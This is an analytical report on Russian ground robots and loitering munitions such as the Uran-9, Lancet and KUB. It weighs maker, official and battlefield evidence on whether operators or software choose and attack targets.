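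A Spanish analyst who uses the Twitter name Abraxas Spa released what he presented as a leaked internal report by BAE Systems, the British arms company. Overt Defense quotes the report as crediting the Uran-9 with "limited autonomous capabilities if (the) signal (was) lost" and a "limited ability to detect, identify and engage enemy forces without manual human intervention". Taken at face value, the second phrase describes an autonomous weapon, though one with limited capability.

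But "limited" can mean "some" or "not enough". Overt Defense presents both phrases as shortcomings that the vehicle "suffered from", while Kohanets includes nearly the same words in a list of technical features. The assessment also seems to draw on Anisimov, since it repeats his verdict that such vehicles cannot perform their tasks "in the classical types of combat operations" and his forecast of another 10 to 15 years. Its repetition of his views is therefore not independent confirmation of the Syrian failures. The claims about autonomy go beyond his published findings, and Overt Defense gives no evidence for them or confirmation from BAE.

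By contrast, a 2019 article on robotic strike vehicles, including the Uran-9, stated that only a human, using remote control, could decide to open fire. The article appeared in the journal of Russia's Academy of Military Science and is summarised in *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021).

The decision chain shows how much depends on the reading. The last column takes the BAE document at its strongest.

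| | Link working | Link lost, vehicle stops | Link lost, software can attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area | Operator | Operator, by where the vehicle was | Operator, by where the vehicle was |
| Kind of target | Operator | No attack | Whoever programmed the software |
| Particular target | Operator | No attack | Software |
| Moment of attack | Operator | No attack | Software |
| Calling it off | Operator | Nothing to call off | Nobody, until the link returns |

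The middle column fits the evidence best. An operator who lost the link to the Uran-9 could neither stop it nor attack with it, whereas a V2U without a modem carries out its attack with no operator connected. If the Uran-9 stood still without firing during its 90 minutes without a link, its time beyond recall was close to zero, even though the outage lasted longer than a 24-minute drone flight.

The trials are still relevant to Russia's stated position. Several of Russia's UN papers call for operators to be able to intervene, and the Uran-9 was designed to allow this, but in Syria its operators could do so only when the radio worked. This makes Russia's practice of listing reliability among the means of human control look more reasonable than it otherwise might.

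The poor picture also weakened human control, because the operator chose the target from a grainy monochrome image. Anisimov warned that operators at a safe distance may struggle to understand what is happening around the vehicle and respond in time, and he listed telling friend from foe among the unsolved problems. That same month, Russian diplomats were arguing that machines would, under certain conditions, identify targets better than people, but in Syria the Uran-9's optical station had reported objects that weren't there.

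### The industry's reply and the vehicle's later history

C4Defence's *Russia’s Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018) reports that an unnamed industry source told Jane's, the defence publisher, in September 2018 that the vehicle had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment" in Syria. The source gave no figures. The upgrade added 12 launchers for Shmel rockets, but the source said engineers were also working to improve the range, response time and data bandwidth, which suggests that the link had not performed well.

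The army kept the Uran-9 and used it in its large Vostok exercise in 2018, according to MilitaryLeak. *Russia’s Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway* (Keller, 2019) reports that Vladimir Dmitriev, the head of Kalashnikov, announced in January 2019 that the army had adopted the vehicle. Ten months later, the ministry was still asking industry for ideas on tactics because it lacked what a Russian state news agency called a "unified concept" for using military robots, according to Defense One's *Russia’s Military Is Writing an Armed-Robot Playbook* (2019).

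In April 2021 the ministry announced a unit of 20 Uran-9s that would study how to use them in combat, according to Bendett and colleagues. In October General Oleg Salyukov told the ministry's newspaper that the Ground Forces would accept the vehicle into service during 2022 and would also run large-scale tests to decide how many to buy, as Cranny-Evans (2021) reported for Janes. Salyukov described acceptance as still to come, so Dmitriev's 2019 announcement was either premature or referred to something less than full acceptance.

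It is unclear whether the tests went ahead after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Kohanets found no verified combat use of the Uran-9 in Ukraine and no public export contract. The Ukrainian research group StateWatch (2026), in *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси*, a study of Russian ground robots, also writes that nobody has seen it on the front line. Both sources are Ukrainian and have reason to report Russian failures, but the claim that the Uran-9 has not appeared at the front is plausible, because drones from both sides watch the front constantly and would probably have filmed a 12-tonne robot tank.

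StateWatch also reports suspicions that the Uran family's developer and two contractors embezzled development money, and writes that only the mine-clearing models have found a use. Price may also explain the Uran-9's absence, since vehicles of its type cost millions of dollars. In 2021 Bendett told Cranny-Evans that the ministry might treat the Uran-9 as expendable, and so had to find a role in which it could afford the losses. The chassis of the Kurier, now the most common Russian ground robot at the front, costs about $11,000.

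StateWatch counted at least 20 types of cheap robot in combat and describes the current machines as remotely operated, with an operator fairly close by. Their radio link is still a weakness. Jammers easily suppress the standard channels, so developers have turned to fibre-optic cable and relay stations.

### A better link or more autonomy

Russian specialists concluded from Syria that the vehicles needed both better remote control and more autonomy. Judging by the source who spoke to Jane's, the manufacturer set out to improve remote control. Anisimov also wanted this, and his proposals included secure communications and better optics. But he also named the low autonomy of current vehicles as a problem, and called for compact, highly autonomous navigation systems that could work without satellites.

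Autonomous navigation would let a robot keep moving or withdraw after losing contact with its operator, but would not let it decide whom to shoot. Anisimov also anticipated "smart" robots that form networks and operate on their own when necessary, but he expected military robots to remain ineffective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he preferred to use them once, against fortified positions, with other troops and repair crews nearby.

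The ministry had greater ambitions. Bendett and colleagues describe officials and military experts who imagined vehicles navigating and carrying out tasks against assigned targets without direct human participation. The Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian state fund for military technology, was developing another robot, the Marker, to test autonomous movement. Bendett and colleagues note that the ministry had not reconciled its assurances of human control with its hope for full autonomy, though they presume that a person would still approve the targets first.

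Interference was one reason to move more functions onto the vehicle. Thomas cites Russian analysts who wrote in 2020 that onboard artificial intelligence would soon protect ground robots from it. By 2025 speed had become another reason. In *Battlefield Robotization*, Burenok (2025) argues that people now slow the cycle from reconnaissance to strike, and he lists a "further reduction of the operator's role" among the research priorities. He draws on the current fighting and does not mention the Uran-9, so his article is not evidence that the Syrian trials led to this view.

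A patent from March 2026 more closely addresses the problem that Anisimov described. According to StateWatch, the Moscow Higher Combined Arms Command School patented a ground robot with a neural-network control system that can return to base automatically when it loses its signal. This function, at least, uses autonomy to withdraw the robot from combat.

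## What Russian makers, officials and operators say about the operator's role

The public knows about the Uran-9's faults because a customer complained, but most of what Russians have said openly about control over drones comes from the sellers: ZALA Aero, its parent Kalashnikov, and Rostec, the state corporation that partly owns Kalashnikov. These companies have said both that an operator stays in charge of the weapon and that the weapon finds and hits targets by itself, sometimes about the same drone in the same month.

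### Two descriptions of one drone

When Kalashnikov presented the Lancet at an exhibition in June 2019, it described the drone as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target", according to Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019). But Army Recognition reported from the same exhibition that Vladimir Dmitriev, then head of Kalashnikov, said a television guidance unit let an operator control the Lancet even in the last stage of its flight.

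A month later ZALA's chief designer, Alexander Zakharov, told the state news agency TASS, in an interview carried by Air Recognition, that the Lancet could independently detect "the assigned target". The word "assigned" implies that a person has already chosen the target and that the drone only has to find it on arrival. The two English sentences are otherwise so alike that they may translate the same Russian one, with "assigned" left out of the first. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, quotes the version without "assigned" and concludes that Kalashnikov was clearly marketing an autonomous weapon, with remote control as an option for the user. That conclusion is much weaker if the word is included.

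Rostec's February 2019 announcement of the KUB contains another misleading translation, calling it one of Kalashnikov's "new intellectual weapons". "Intellectual" is a literal rendering of *интеллектуальный*, which Russian arms makers use much as English-speaking ones use "smart". Armies had "smart" bombs decades before any bomb used a neural network, so the term does not necessarily mean that a weapon has one.

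Officials have also made both kinds of statement, though usually about different periods. The defence ministry wanted AI to help operators decide faster, an approach that Bendett (2023), in *Roles and Implications of AI in the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict*, calls "operator-centric". Yet in 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, the state fund behind the Marker robot, said that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they could act faster, more accurately and more selectively. In 2022 an unnamed military source told the state agency RIA Novosti that reconnaissance and strike drones would receive a digital catalogue of NATO equipment. The drones would use onboard software to recognise vehicles and would send a map of enemy positions to the command post. Allen quotes this passage, which describes software that identifies targets but does not mention software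 deciding to attack them.

Bode and Watts found that most makers of loitering munitions worldwide advertise that an operator authorises each strike, watches through a two-way link and can break off the attack. A Russian company that promises the same is following industry custom, so its promise is weak evidence of what soldiers do with the drone.

### The KUB in Kyiv

On 12 March 2022 a small drone came down in the Podil district of Kyiv. 19FortyFive's *Putin's Kamikaze Drones Are Going to War in Ukraine* (2022) suggests that Ukrainian rifle fire damaged it or that it crashed on its own. Kahn's *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots* (2022) reports that the warhead did not explode and that weapons experts identified the wreck as a KUB from photographs on social media.

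Three days later, Kallenborn wrote in *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?* (2022) that the KUB's manufacturer said the drone could select and strike targets either from coordinates or autonomously. On autonomous targeting, he cited PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, which had written that the KUB could recognise and classify objects in real time once soldiers uploaded an image. WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) spread the claim further. WIRED added that it was unclear whether the drone had worked this way in Ukraine, but Allen complains that other outlets repeated the story without that caveat.

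Allen checked the two Kalashnikov documents behind the claim. He found that one, the text on visual identification that Bode and Watts also examined, advertised a ZALA product for industry and agriculture and did not mention military use. He also doubted that ZALA could simply have moved the software into a weapon. ZALA would have needed new training images, and an enemy's vehicles are far harder to photograph than customers' property.

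The other document was the February 2019 announcement. In Rostec's English text, the KUB delivers its charge to coordinates that the crew sets by hand "or to the image from the guidance target load". "Target load" is a literal translation of *целевая нагрузка*, the usual Russian term for a drone's payload, which here must mean its camera. So the crew either enters the coordinates or uses the camera's image. Allen points out that many guided weapons without modern AI work this way. A Rostec executive had also compared the KUB to Israel's Orbiter 1K, whose operators watch the video and pick the target on the screen.

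Allen's last argument was that Kalashnikov, which was promoting the KUB heavily and had boasted of its work on automated weapons, would hardly have kept quiet if the KUB chose its own targets. Arguments from silence are often weak, but the company's president, Alan Lushnikov, soon gave this one some support. In August 2022 he said Kalashnikov was still "moving toward" guidance that recognises a target by its image without further help from an operator. He also said that the KUB and the Lancet were not designed to hit moving targets, and called this "a feature", according to Air Recognition's *Kalashnikov Group plans to further develop loitering munitions*.

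Lushnikov was describing image recognition in guided missiles, so his remark doesn't strictly rule out a KUB that could recognise a parked vehicle. But the company's later advertising also suggests that the KUB couldn't. Rostec's *Kalashnikov Created Russia's First Tactical Guided Munition* (2026) presents electro-optical guidance against moving targets as the "fundamental difference" of a new model, the KUB-10ME, so this guidance can't have been standard in the drone that fell on Kyiv four years earlier.

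Photographs of the wreckage did not settle the question either, because they show which model it was but not what program it was running. Bendett wrote in July 2023 that the KUB's rare and often ineffective use had not confirmed its supposedly advanced capabilities. The KUB-10ME may reopen the question. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition 'soon to appear on frontline'* that Lushnikov said in August 2026 that it would soon appear at the front, and that Kalashnikov claims it has an "AI-supported" seeker. The company pairs it with a drone that can relay radio signals, which suggests that the company still expects an operator to have a link for much of the flight.

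### Lancets that share targets

In June 2023 Russian Telegram channels reported that one Lancet could search an area, detect targets with a neural network and send their images to a second Lancet, which would carry out the strike. Bendett thought this technically credible but noted that other drones, such as the Orlan-10, usually did the scouting. He also found little proof or official confirmation for claims of this kind. The reports leave out whether anyone on the ground had to approve the image before the second Lancet attacked, which is the most important detail for human control.

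ZALA's claims later that year went further in one respect. According to Kyiv Post, the manufacturer said an operator loads data about an area before launch, and the Lancet then flies there and scans for targets with no link to the operator. If it finds several, it picks the most valuable, for example an air-defence system over an artillery piece. A drone that did this would be an autonomous weapon. The claim also addressed a problem with the product, as Ukrainian jammers had been disabling Lancets by cutting their control signal.

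The same Kyiv Post article describes an operator setting off the larger Lancet's warhead by remote control after a protective net has caught the drone. To do this, the operator needs a working link to the drone at the end of the attack.

The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Lancets had trouble with lock-on in late 2023 and early 2024, and that footage from January shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle and then veering away at the last minute. A Lancet that could lose a vehicle its operator had marked was not ready to find and attack targets on its own, however well it could rank them.

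In April 2026 Bondar still described a human crew selecting the Lancet's target. The crew receives video from a reconnaissance drone at a ground station, selects the target, and sends its coordinates and image to the Lancet, either before launch or before the final approach. Lancets have improved since 2022, when Lushnikov said they couldn't hit fast-moving targets, and ZALA now says they can. A maker's statement about what a drone can't do may therefore be true when made but out of date within a year or two.

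### The operator's account of "Ira"

Soldiers who fly the Lancet have said much less in public than its makers. One told a Russian television channel that he can switch on an aid called "Ira" in the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job". Bondar, who found the interview, reports that the aid refines the drone's guidance for a precise hit, including on fast-moving armoured vehicles.

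The operator's account is somewhat credible because he claims far less for the weapon than the manufacturer did in late 2023, although a soldier on wartime television has good reason to praise his weapon. His superiors probably approved the interview. He says he finds the vehicle and decides to hit it before Ira does anything, and the software then finishes the attack he has begun.

The crew sets the area and the kind of target, and the operator picks the particular target and the moment of attack. Ira only steers, so it is a form of lock-on, even if "takes over" sounds like more. Bondar also cites reports that upgraded Lancets can aim for a vehicle's weak points. If Ira does this, software chooses where on the vehicle the warhead hits, but a person has still chosen the vehicle. It is less clear whether the operator can switch Ira off again. If he can, he can call off the attack for as long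 as his link works. If he can't, he has no way to call it off after switching Ira on, even with a perfect signal.

Bondar connects Ira with IRRA, software that ZALA sells for its civilian drones. IRRA runs on the drone and searches live video from ordinary and thermal cameras for faults in pipelines and power equipment, the edges of floods and the hot spots of fires. When it finds one, it marks the place on the video, calculates its coordinates and sends an alert to the ground station. Bondar infers that the Lancet uses the same software architecture.

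It is plausible that Ira is related to IRRA, because both come from ZALA and the names sound nearly the same. But Ira is also a common Russian woman's name, short for Irina, and soldiers often name their equipment after women. IRRA finds objects and reports them to a person, while Ira steers a warhead toward a target a person has already found. The two programs could share image-processing code, but ZALA might have written the steering part separately.

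If Bondar is right, ZALA's drones carry software that can detect and classify objects, and it could be retrained to look for trucks instead of fires. This would make it easier for the company to build a Lancet that selects its own targets, but it would not mean that the operator in the interview was flying one.

### The Marker robot and Western tanks

Dmitry Rogozin, a politician and former head of the Russian space agency, made the boldest Russian claim about automatic target recognition. In January 2023 he said that the Marker ground robot would receive electronic images of Abrams and Leopard tanks as soon as Ukraine got the tanks. Army Recognition quotes him as saying that the robot would then be able to detect the tanks and hit them with anti-tank missiles "automatically". He also said that it could locate targets up to about 15 km away.

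On 2 February Rogozin announced that several Markers had reached Donbas and promised to start loading target images and combat algorithms, so the robots could not yet recognise a Leopard tank. Writing for the Modern War Institute that month, Bendett could not tell whether an operator would drive the Marker by remote control, approve the targets it found, or only supervise while it chose them. He also suspected that the deployment had something to do with Rogozin's talent for self-promotion. The developers' best-known test, in 2021, was a navigation test that sent several Markers through a forest to a preselected destination.

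By July 2023 Bendett thought the Marker was more likely to serve as a stationary base for tethered reconnaissance drones. In January 2025 the version with anti-tank missiles was still in testing, according to www1.ru's *Footage Emerges of Tests of the Long-Awaited "Marker" Combat Robot* (2025). Levytska's *Russia uses at least 20 types of ground robotic systems in war* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Ukrainian group StateWatch listed the Marker and the Uran-9 among projects that had "remained largely demonstrative".

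Army Recognition's *Russian Army Deploys Marker Drones for the First Time in Ukraine* makes a contrary claim, citing the Polish research centre OSW, that Markers with AGS-17 grenade launchers took part in an attack at Berdychi. The article gives the AGS-17 the wrong calibre (40 mm instead of 30). It also dates the event from the creation of a "Northern Military Region", which is probably a misreading of *СВО*, the Russian abbreviation for "special military operation". Someone may have confused the Marker with one of the cheaper robots that are common at the front. Even if the identification is right, an AGS-17 is not a suitable weapon against an Abrams, and its presence on a robot doesn't establish who fired it.

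### Kronshtadt's swarms as a test of makers' claims

In November 2021 Sergei Bogatikov, the director of Kronshtadt, which makes the large Orion drone, said that the company's goal was to move away from human control. An operator would give a swarm a task in a given area, and the drones would divide the roles and set the priorities themselves. According to Cranny-Evans in *Leveraging AI to Enable Autonomous Target Engagement*, Bogatikov saw identifying targets correctly as the main difficulty and thought that using weapons automatically would be straightforward after that. Cranny-Evans suspected that the company was only exploring what AI could reliably do.

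At the Dubai Airshow that week, Kronshtadt exhibited a workstation from which an operator would supervise a group of drones run by a computer, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Dubai Airshow 2021* (2021). The company promised factory trials for 2022, according to TASS's *Russia rolls out cutting-edge system to control swarm of drones* (2021). Its planned Grom combat drone was to lead up to ten small drones named Molniya, which are unrelated to the plywood Molniya now used in Ukraine.

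Bondar reports that Kronshtadt announced in 2023 that it would develop swarm software with another drone maker, which she takes as a sign that its own efforts had failed. The Grom was still in development in 2024, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. She found no verifiable evidence that Kronshtadt's swarms had reached the field, and the Ukrainian soldiers she asked could not confirm any use of them. Since Russia readily tries unfinished weapons in combat, she concludes that the swarms never got beyond the concept stage. Bogatikov said in TASS's *Orion combat drone utilizes AI to become more autonomous, UAV developer says* (2021) that the Orion was becoming more autonomous "stage-by-stage", but Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found none of the advanced computing that onboard AI usually needs.

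One company in financial trouble is a small sample, and Bondar chose it as a cautionary tale. But a healthier company has not publicly reported much more progress. In April 2026 Rostec (2026) reported a test in which one operator controlled ten loitering munitions against practice targets at a proving ground. Rostec wrote in the same paragraph that a neural network identifies the targets and sets the order of attack, but that a human operator confirms the target before the swarm strikes.

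This is more human control than Russia's UN papers require, since they do not rule out software picking the particular target. Rostec left out details that determine how much control the operator has, such as how long the operator looks at the picture and what happens if the link fails after confirmation.

If each description were accurate, the decisions would fall as follows:

| | Lancet with "Ira" | Lancet as advertised in late 2023 | Kronshtadt's goal of 2021 | Rostec's swarm of 2026 |
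| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area | Crew | Crew, before launch | Operator | Crew |
| Kind of target | Crew | Planner, through priorities in the software | Operator, in outline | Engineers, through what the network recognises |
| Particular target | Operator | Software | Software | Software proposes, operator confirms |
| Moment of attack | Operator | Software | Software | Operator, by confirming |
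| Calling it off | Operator, if the link holds and "Ira" can be switched off | Nobody, without a link | Supervising operator, while the link holds | Not stated |

Only the "Ira" column describes something a person says he has done in combat. The makers were describing products, and may not know how the army uses them or may not be free to say. In 2022 Lushnikov told TASS that the army had begun to use ZALA's drones actively, citing "the publications". TASS's *Russian army begins to actively use ZALA drones* (2022) reports that Rostec was already calling the KUB and the Lancet widely used, although the Lancet appeared in large numbers only that October.

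Russian weapons announcements also serve to impress foreign governments, and Bendett and colleagues write that "the message itself becomes the weapon". Admissions of a weapon's limits are therefore better evidence than claims about its abilities. Lushnikov's account of what the KUB could not hit would not have helped sell it, and the Lancet operator described a larger role for himself than ZALA's advertising did. Kronshtadt's record is a good reason to disbelieve a promise of autonomy until someone finds the hardware. But a drone may be autonomous even if no one has advertised it that way. The V2U, the drone with the strongest evidence of selecting its own targets, has no known maker to advertise it.

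## Lancet strikes: video and captured munitions

Russian forces have used the Lancet so often that there is plenty of evidence to check ZALA's advertising against. Bondar puts the number of Lancet launches in September 2025 at roughly 400. In the same month, Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, which cost about a tenth as much. Russian units and ZALA publish videos of Lancet strikes, and Ukrainian specialists have taken captured Lancets apart.

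### An ordinary attack, step by step

Before a Lancet attack, a longer-range reconnaissance drone such as the Orlan-10 or the SuperCam usually finds the target and sends video to a ground station, according to the Kyiv Independent. In guidance from February 2023, Ukraine's General Staff observed that Lancets struck while Russian reconnaissance drones were operating. Faragasso cites this guidance in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*.

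The ground station's crew picks the target, sends the target's coordinates and image to the Lancet, and chooses the warhead. According to www1.ru (2025), the crew uses a shaped charge against armour and a fragmentation charge against people and fortifications, so by launch it has largely decided what kind of target to strike. Two soldiers then launch the drone from a catapult.

An operator watches video from the Lancet's nose camera as it flies to the target area. The Lancet can stay in the air tracking a target until the operator orders the attack, according to Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP), which keeps a database of foreign parts in Russian weapons. During the dive, the operator can steer by hand or let the lock-on software steer. A rangefinder sets off the warhead at a fixed distance from the target so that a protective cage doesn't stop the blast.

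| Step | What people do | What software or sensors do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the target | Reconnaissance crew watches the video | May mark and classify objects |
| Choosing the target | Ground station crew decides | May suggest priorities |
| Flight to the area | Operator supervises or steers | Satellite navigation, autopilot |
| Order to attack | Operator gives it | No confirmed role |
| Dive | Operator steers or watches | Lock-on steers, if the operator uses it |
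| Detonation | Nothing | Rangefinder triggers the warhead |

The entries with "may" rest on Bondar's inference that IRRA, ZALA's software for finding objects in video, also supports the company's military reconnaissance drones. The evidence for lock-on is much stronger. Even if IRRA does everything she suggests, it proposes targets to people watching the same video. In this sequence, the ground station crew and the Lancet's operator both see the target before the Lancet hits it.

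### What the box on the screen can prove

In October 2023 Russian Telegram channels pointed out a new feature in two Lancet videos: a thin green box that appeared around the aiming mark during the dive, with the message "target acquired". One video showed a strike on a Czech-made rocket launcher near Shcherbinovka, the other a strike on a Czech-made self-propelled gun. The channel Military Chronicles concluded that Lancets were already operating "automatically" over the battlefield, according to EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets*. The article first treats this as a possibility, but a few paragraphs later it states as fact that the drone struck both targets without human intervention.

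The box around the target in Lancet video means that software is tracking part of the image, but it doesn't establish who placed the box or whether the software is also steering. An operator could have marked the target and let the software steer the dive. The software could also have suggested the target while the operator flew the drone by hand, or it could have both selected the target and steered. The video would look the same in each case. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* makes the narrower point that nobody can tell from video alone whether the box guides the drone or only highlights the target for the operator. The computer that draws the box might not be on the drone, since a ground station can run a tracker on the video it receives.

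The videos are also a biased sample. A Lancet destroys itself when it strikes, so its nose-camera footage survives only if it was transmitted by radio during the flight. Every such video therefore comes from a flight whose video signal held almost to the end. If a Lancet loses its link entirely and finishes the attack on its own, there is no nose-camera footage after the link is lost, and at best a reconnaissance drone films the explosion from a distance.

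Clear video of a whole dive doesn't prove that the operator could still intervene. The drone receives commands near the target, while the operator receives the video far away, so a jammer beside the target can cut off the commands and leave the video intact.

The people who publish footage also select what to show. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for March 16-20, 2026* (2026) reports that the pro-Russian project LostArmour, which works largely from published footage, counted slightly more than 100 Lancets a month in early 2026. If the launch rate was still near the 400 a month of September 2025, about three in four launches left no public trace. The rate may well have fallen since then, so this is only a rough estimate.

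Even the claimed result of a strike can be wrong. RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes a Ukrainian officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online although it still worked. Video is good evidence that a Lancet reached an object and of what the object looked like, but not of who or what chose it.

### When the lock failed

A failed attack gives better evidence than the successful ones about how the Lancet is steered. In footage from late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

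The tracking software is a more likely cause of the drone's swerve into a heap of debris than a clumsy correction by the operator or a mechanical fault. An operator who had marked a vehicle would have no reason to steer into debris. The tracker could easily make this error because the vehicle grows and changes shape on the screen as the drone gets closer. If a nearby heap with sharp edges and strong shadows then matches the stored image better, the tracking box jumps to the heap and the drone follows.

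If so, the operator picked the vehicle and the software in effect switched to debris. In the decision chain for a lock-on attack, the operator chooses the particular target, but that choice determines what is hit only if the tracker stays on the target. The debris was a harmless substitute in this case, but a parked car next to the vehicle might have been an equally good match.

About two weeks later, on 14 February 2024, the journalist David Hambling noted in *Forbes* that no recent Lancet video had the "target locked" message or the box. He suggested that ZALA had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Breaking Defense asked three specialists, Stacie Pettyjohn, Alexander Kott and Samuel Bendett, and all found this plausible. Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, said he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist.

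Hambling's evidence was only about two weeks of videos, and the theory of a lasting withdrawal soon looked weaker. On 1 March, SOFX's *Russia's Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the operator's display now named the type of vehicle, such as a Leopard 2 tank, instead of showing the earlier general message about the lock. ZALA may have withdrawn the old version and replaced it within weeks, or it may have just changed the display.

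A correct label suggests that the software can classify what it follows, which a simple tracker can't do. An operator could have entered the name by hand, though that seems unlikely during an attack. SOFX interpreted the labels as a possible step toward a Lancet that selects its own targets, but the same article reported that scout drones still found the target first and that the crew directed the Lancet to it. In that sequence, the software confirms a target that a person has already chosen.

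ZALA claimed less for the Lancet in August 2025 than in its advertising of late 2023. It said that the operator points to the object and the Lancet itself then holds the target, even if it is moving fast. This is ordinary lock-on, and it matches the account of the operator who described "Ira" finishing an attack that he had begun.

In May 2026 a Russian unit called Vega released footage of selected Lancet strikes. *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (www1.ru, 2026) describes the Lancets as equipped with "the IRRA intelligent guidance and target recognition system", which supports Bondar's view that the Lancet uses software from ZALA's civilian drones. The 13 targets included a tank, two radars, a minivan, two trucks and three pickups carrying personnel. The footage doesn't establish who decided that the minivan was a military target.

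### How long a Lancet is beyond recall

ZALA advertises a maximum speed of 80 to 110 km/h for the Lancet-3. The Kyiv Independent gives a stated top speed of around 300 km/h, which probably refers to the dive. There is no published lock-on distance for the Lancet, so the nearest substitute is data on Ukrainian drones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that their software used to recognise targets at 300 metres and now does so at about 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions.

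If the link fails at the instant of lock-on, the Lancet is beyond recall for the following times:

| Distance at lock-on | At 80 km/h | At 110 km/h | At 300 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 m | 14 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1 km | 45 seconds | 33 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 2 km | 90 seconds | 65 seconds | 24 seconds |

A real attack probably mixes these speeds, with a slow approach and a faster dive. In the bottom left corner, a surviving link would help a lot, because 90 seconds is long enough for somebody to walk up to the target and for the operator to notice. A working link hardly matters in the top right corner, because nobody can see a new face on the screen, understand what it means and turn a drone away in four seconds.

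In late 2023 ZALA advertised a Lancet that would fly without a link to its operator. Over the advertised range of 40 km, the operator would be unable to recall it for 22 to 30 minutes, or longer if it circled. Better lock-on software can also lengthen the time when the operator cannot recall the munition, though by far less. A tracker that works from 2 km instead of 300 metres lets the operator hand over control earlier, so there is almost seven times as long for the link to fail before impact.

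### The strike on the Magura V7

On 4 June 2025 ZALA announced that Russian troops protecting Crimea had used a Lancet to disable a Magura V7, a Ukrainian uncrewed boat. The boat carried two American-made Sidewinder anti-aircraft missiles, according to TASS's *Russia uses Lancet loitering munition in protecting Crimea, destroying unmanned boats*. SOFX reports that the Magura V7 is about 7 metres long and can reach 39 knots (72 km/h).

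The boat is a fair test of lock-on. At full speed it covers 20 metres a second, nearly three times its own length, so even a half-second delay in the video or the commands could make an operator miss. A tracker on board the Lancet avoids that delay. Bondar lists the strike among the signs that Lancets are moving from direct operator control toward "supervised autonomy", in which a person starts the attack and software then carries out most of it.

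But she also reports that Ukrainian technical specialists who spoke to CSIS examined the footage and thought a person was probably steering the drone to the end. They found its manoeuvres hard to reconcile with an independent onboard algorithm.

Bondar doesn't describe which manoeuvres the specialists meant, but a tracker and a human pilot would plausibly fly differently. A basic tracker turns the drone toward the target in every frame, which produces a fairly smooth curve that trails behind a moving target. A person guesses where the boat is going, overshoots and corrects. However, waves, wind and a swerving boat can also make a tracker's path look ragged, and better guidance software aims ahead of the target much as a person does. The specialists' reading is informed opinion about one video, and the flight data could overturn it.

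Ukrainians who think a person steered the Lancet in the video have little reason to play the weapon down, since Ukraine usually has an interest in stressing the autonomy of Russian weapons. ZALA, as reported by TASS, claimed a hit but did not claim that software had steered the Lancet. The dispute is about what others have inferred from the hit. A skilled operator can strike a fast target by hand, so the hit alone is weak evidence that software was steering.

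Lancets have attacked other boats since. In April 2026, www1.ru (2026) described a strike on a rarer type of boat with a machine gun and a launch pad for small drones, and wrote that the Lancet's guidance corrects its path in real time for waves and manoeuvres. Either a human operator or an automatic tracker would make such corrections, so the description does not show which one was steering.

### Inside captured Lancets

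Ukrainians opened a captured Lancet in March 2023 and found a Jetson TX2, an older Nvidia computer from the same line as the one in the V2U. Faragasso, who reviewed images of several wrecks for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, also lists a Swiss navigation module that receives signals from four satellite systems and resists jamming.

Lancets carried a computer suited to image recognition by March 2023, months before the "target acquired" videos appeared in October. Until then, nobody outside Russia had seen a sign of lock-on, let alone of target selection. The computer may have been running an early version of the tracker or compressing video, or it may have been installed for software that wasn't ready. Its presence alone didn't show that the Lancet chose its own targets.

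The summary of Faragasso's report presents a guess as fact when it states that the Jetson "enables the drone system to autonomously seek and track specific objects". He is more careful in the detailed section, where he writes that Russian designers can program such modules to identify possible targets, pass the information to an operator on the ground and help with an accurate strike. That wording describes what the hardware allows and keeps the operator involved in the attack.

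A manufacturer is unlikely to buy computers and leave them idle, but the price of the Lancet's computer does not show that it is used for more than lock-on. Developers of AI-assisted weapons told Euromaidan Press, in its report on HUR's findings, that Nvidia boards are expensive for a drone that flies only once. Euromaidan Press' *GUR* (another abbreviation for HUR) adds that Ukrainians often make do with cheaper boards. But a Lancet costs around $50,000 by Bondar's figure, so a computer worth a few hundred dollars adds about 1%, which ZALA could afford for lock-on alone.

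On 23 March 2026 HUR published an examination of the Lancet and the Scalpel, a smaller drone from another Russian design bureau, and identified 62 electronic components in the two. ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) reports HUR as saying that an operator guides both drones in real time, but that Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous targeting to the Lancet, including modules based on the Jetson.

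ArmyInform's English version says "autonomous targeting", while Euromaidan Press translates the same phrase as "autonomous guidance". Both probably render *наведення*, the Ukrainian for aiming or guiding a weapon onto a target. "Autonomous targeting" sounds like software that chooses targets, but "autonomous guidance" could mean no more than lock-on, which the Lancet already had. HUR's statement therefore doesn't establish that Russia is trying to make the Lancet select targets, though ZALA's 2023 advertising suggests that it would like to.

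HUR's statement about the operator is the strongest evidence on the current Lancet, because HUR has the wrecks and would have drawn more attention by reporting that the drone hunted by itself. The aircraft also fits that description. Khomenko notes in *Russia Unleashes Next-Gen Lancet Drone With Extended Range and Deadlier Payload* that photographs of the 2025 model show an antenna system. An antenna doesn't prove that an operator was in control on a given flight, but it would be strange to keep improving the radio on a drone that no longer needed one.

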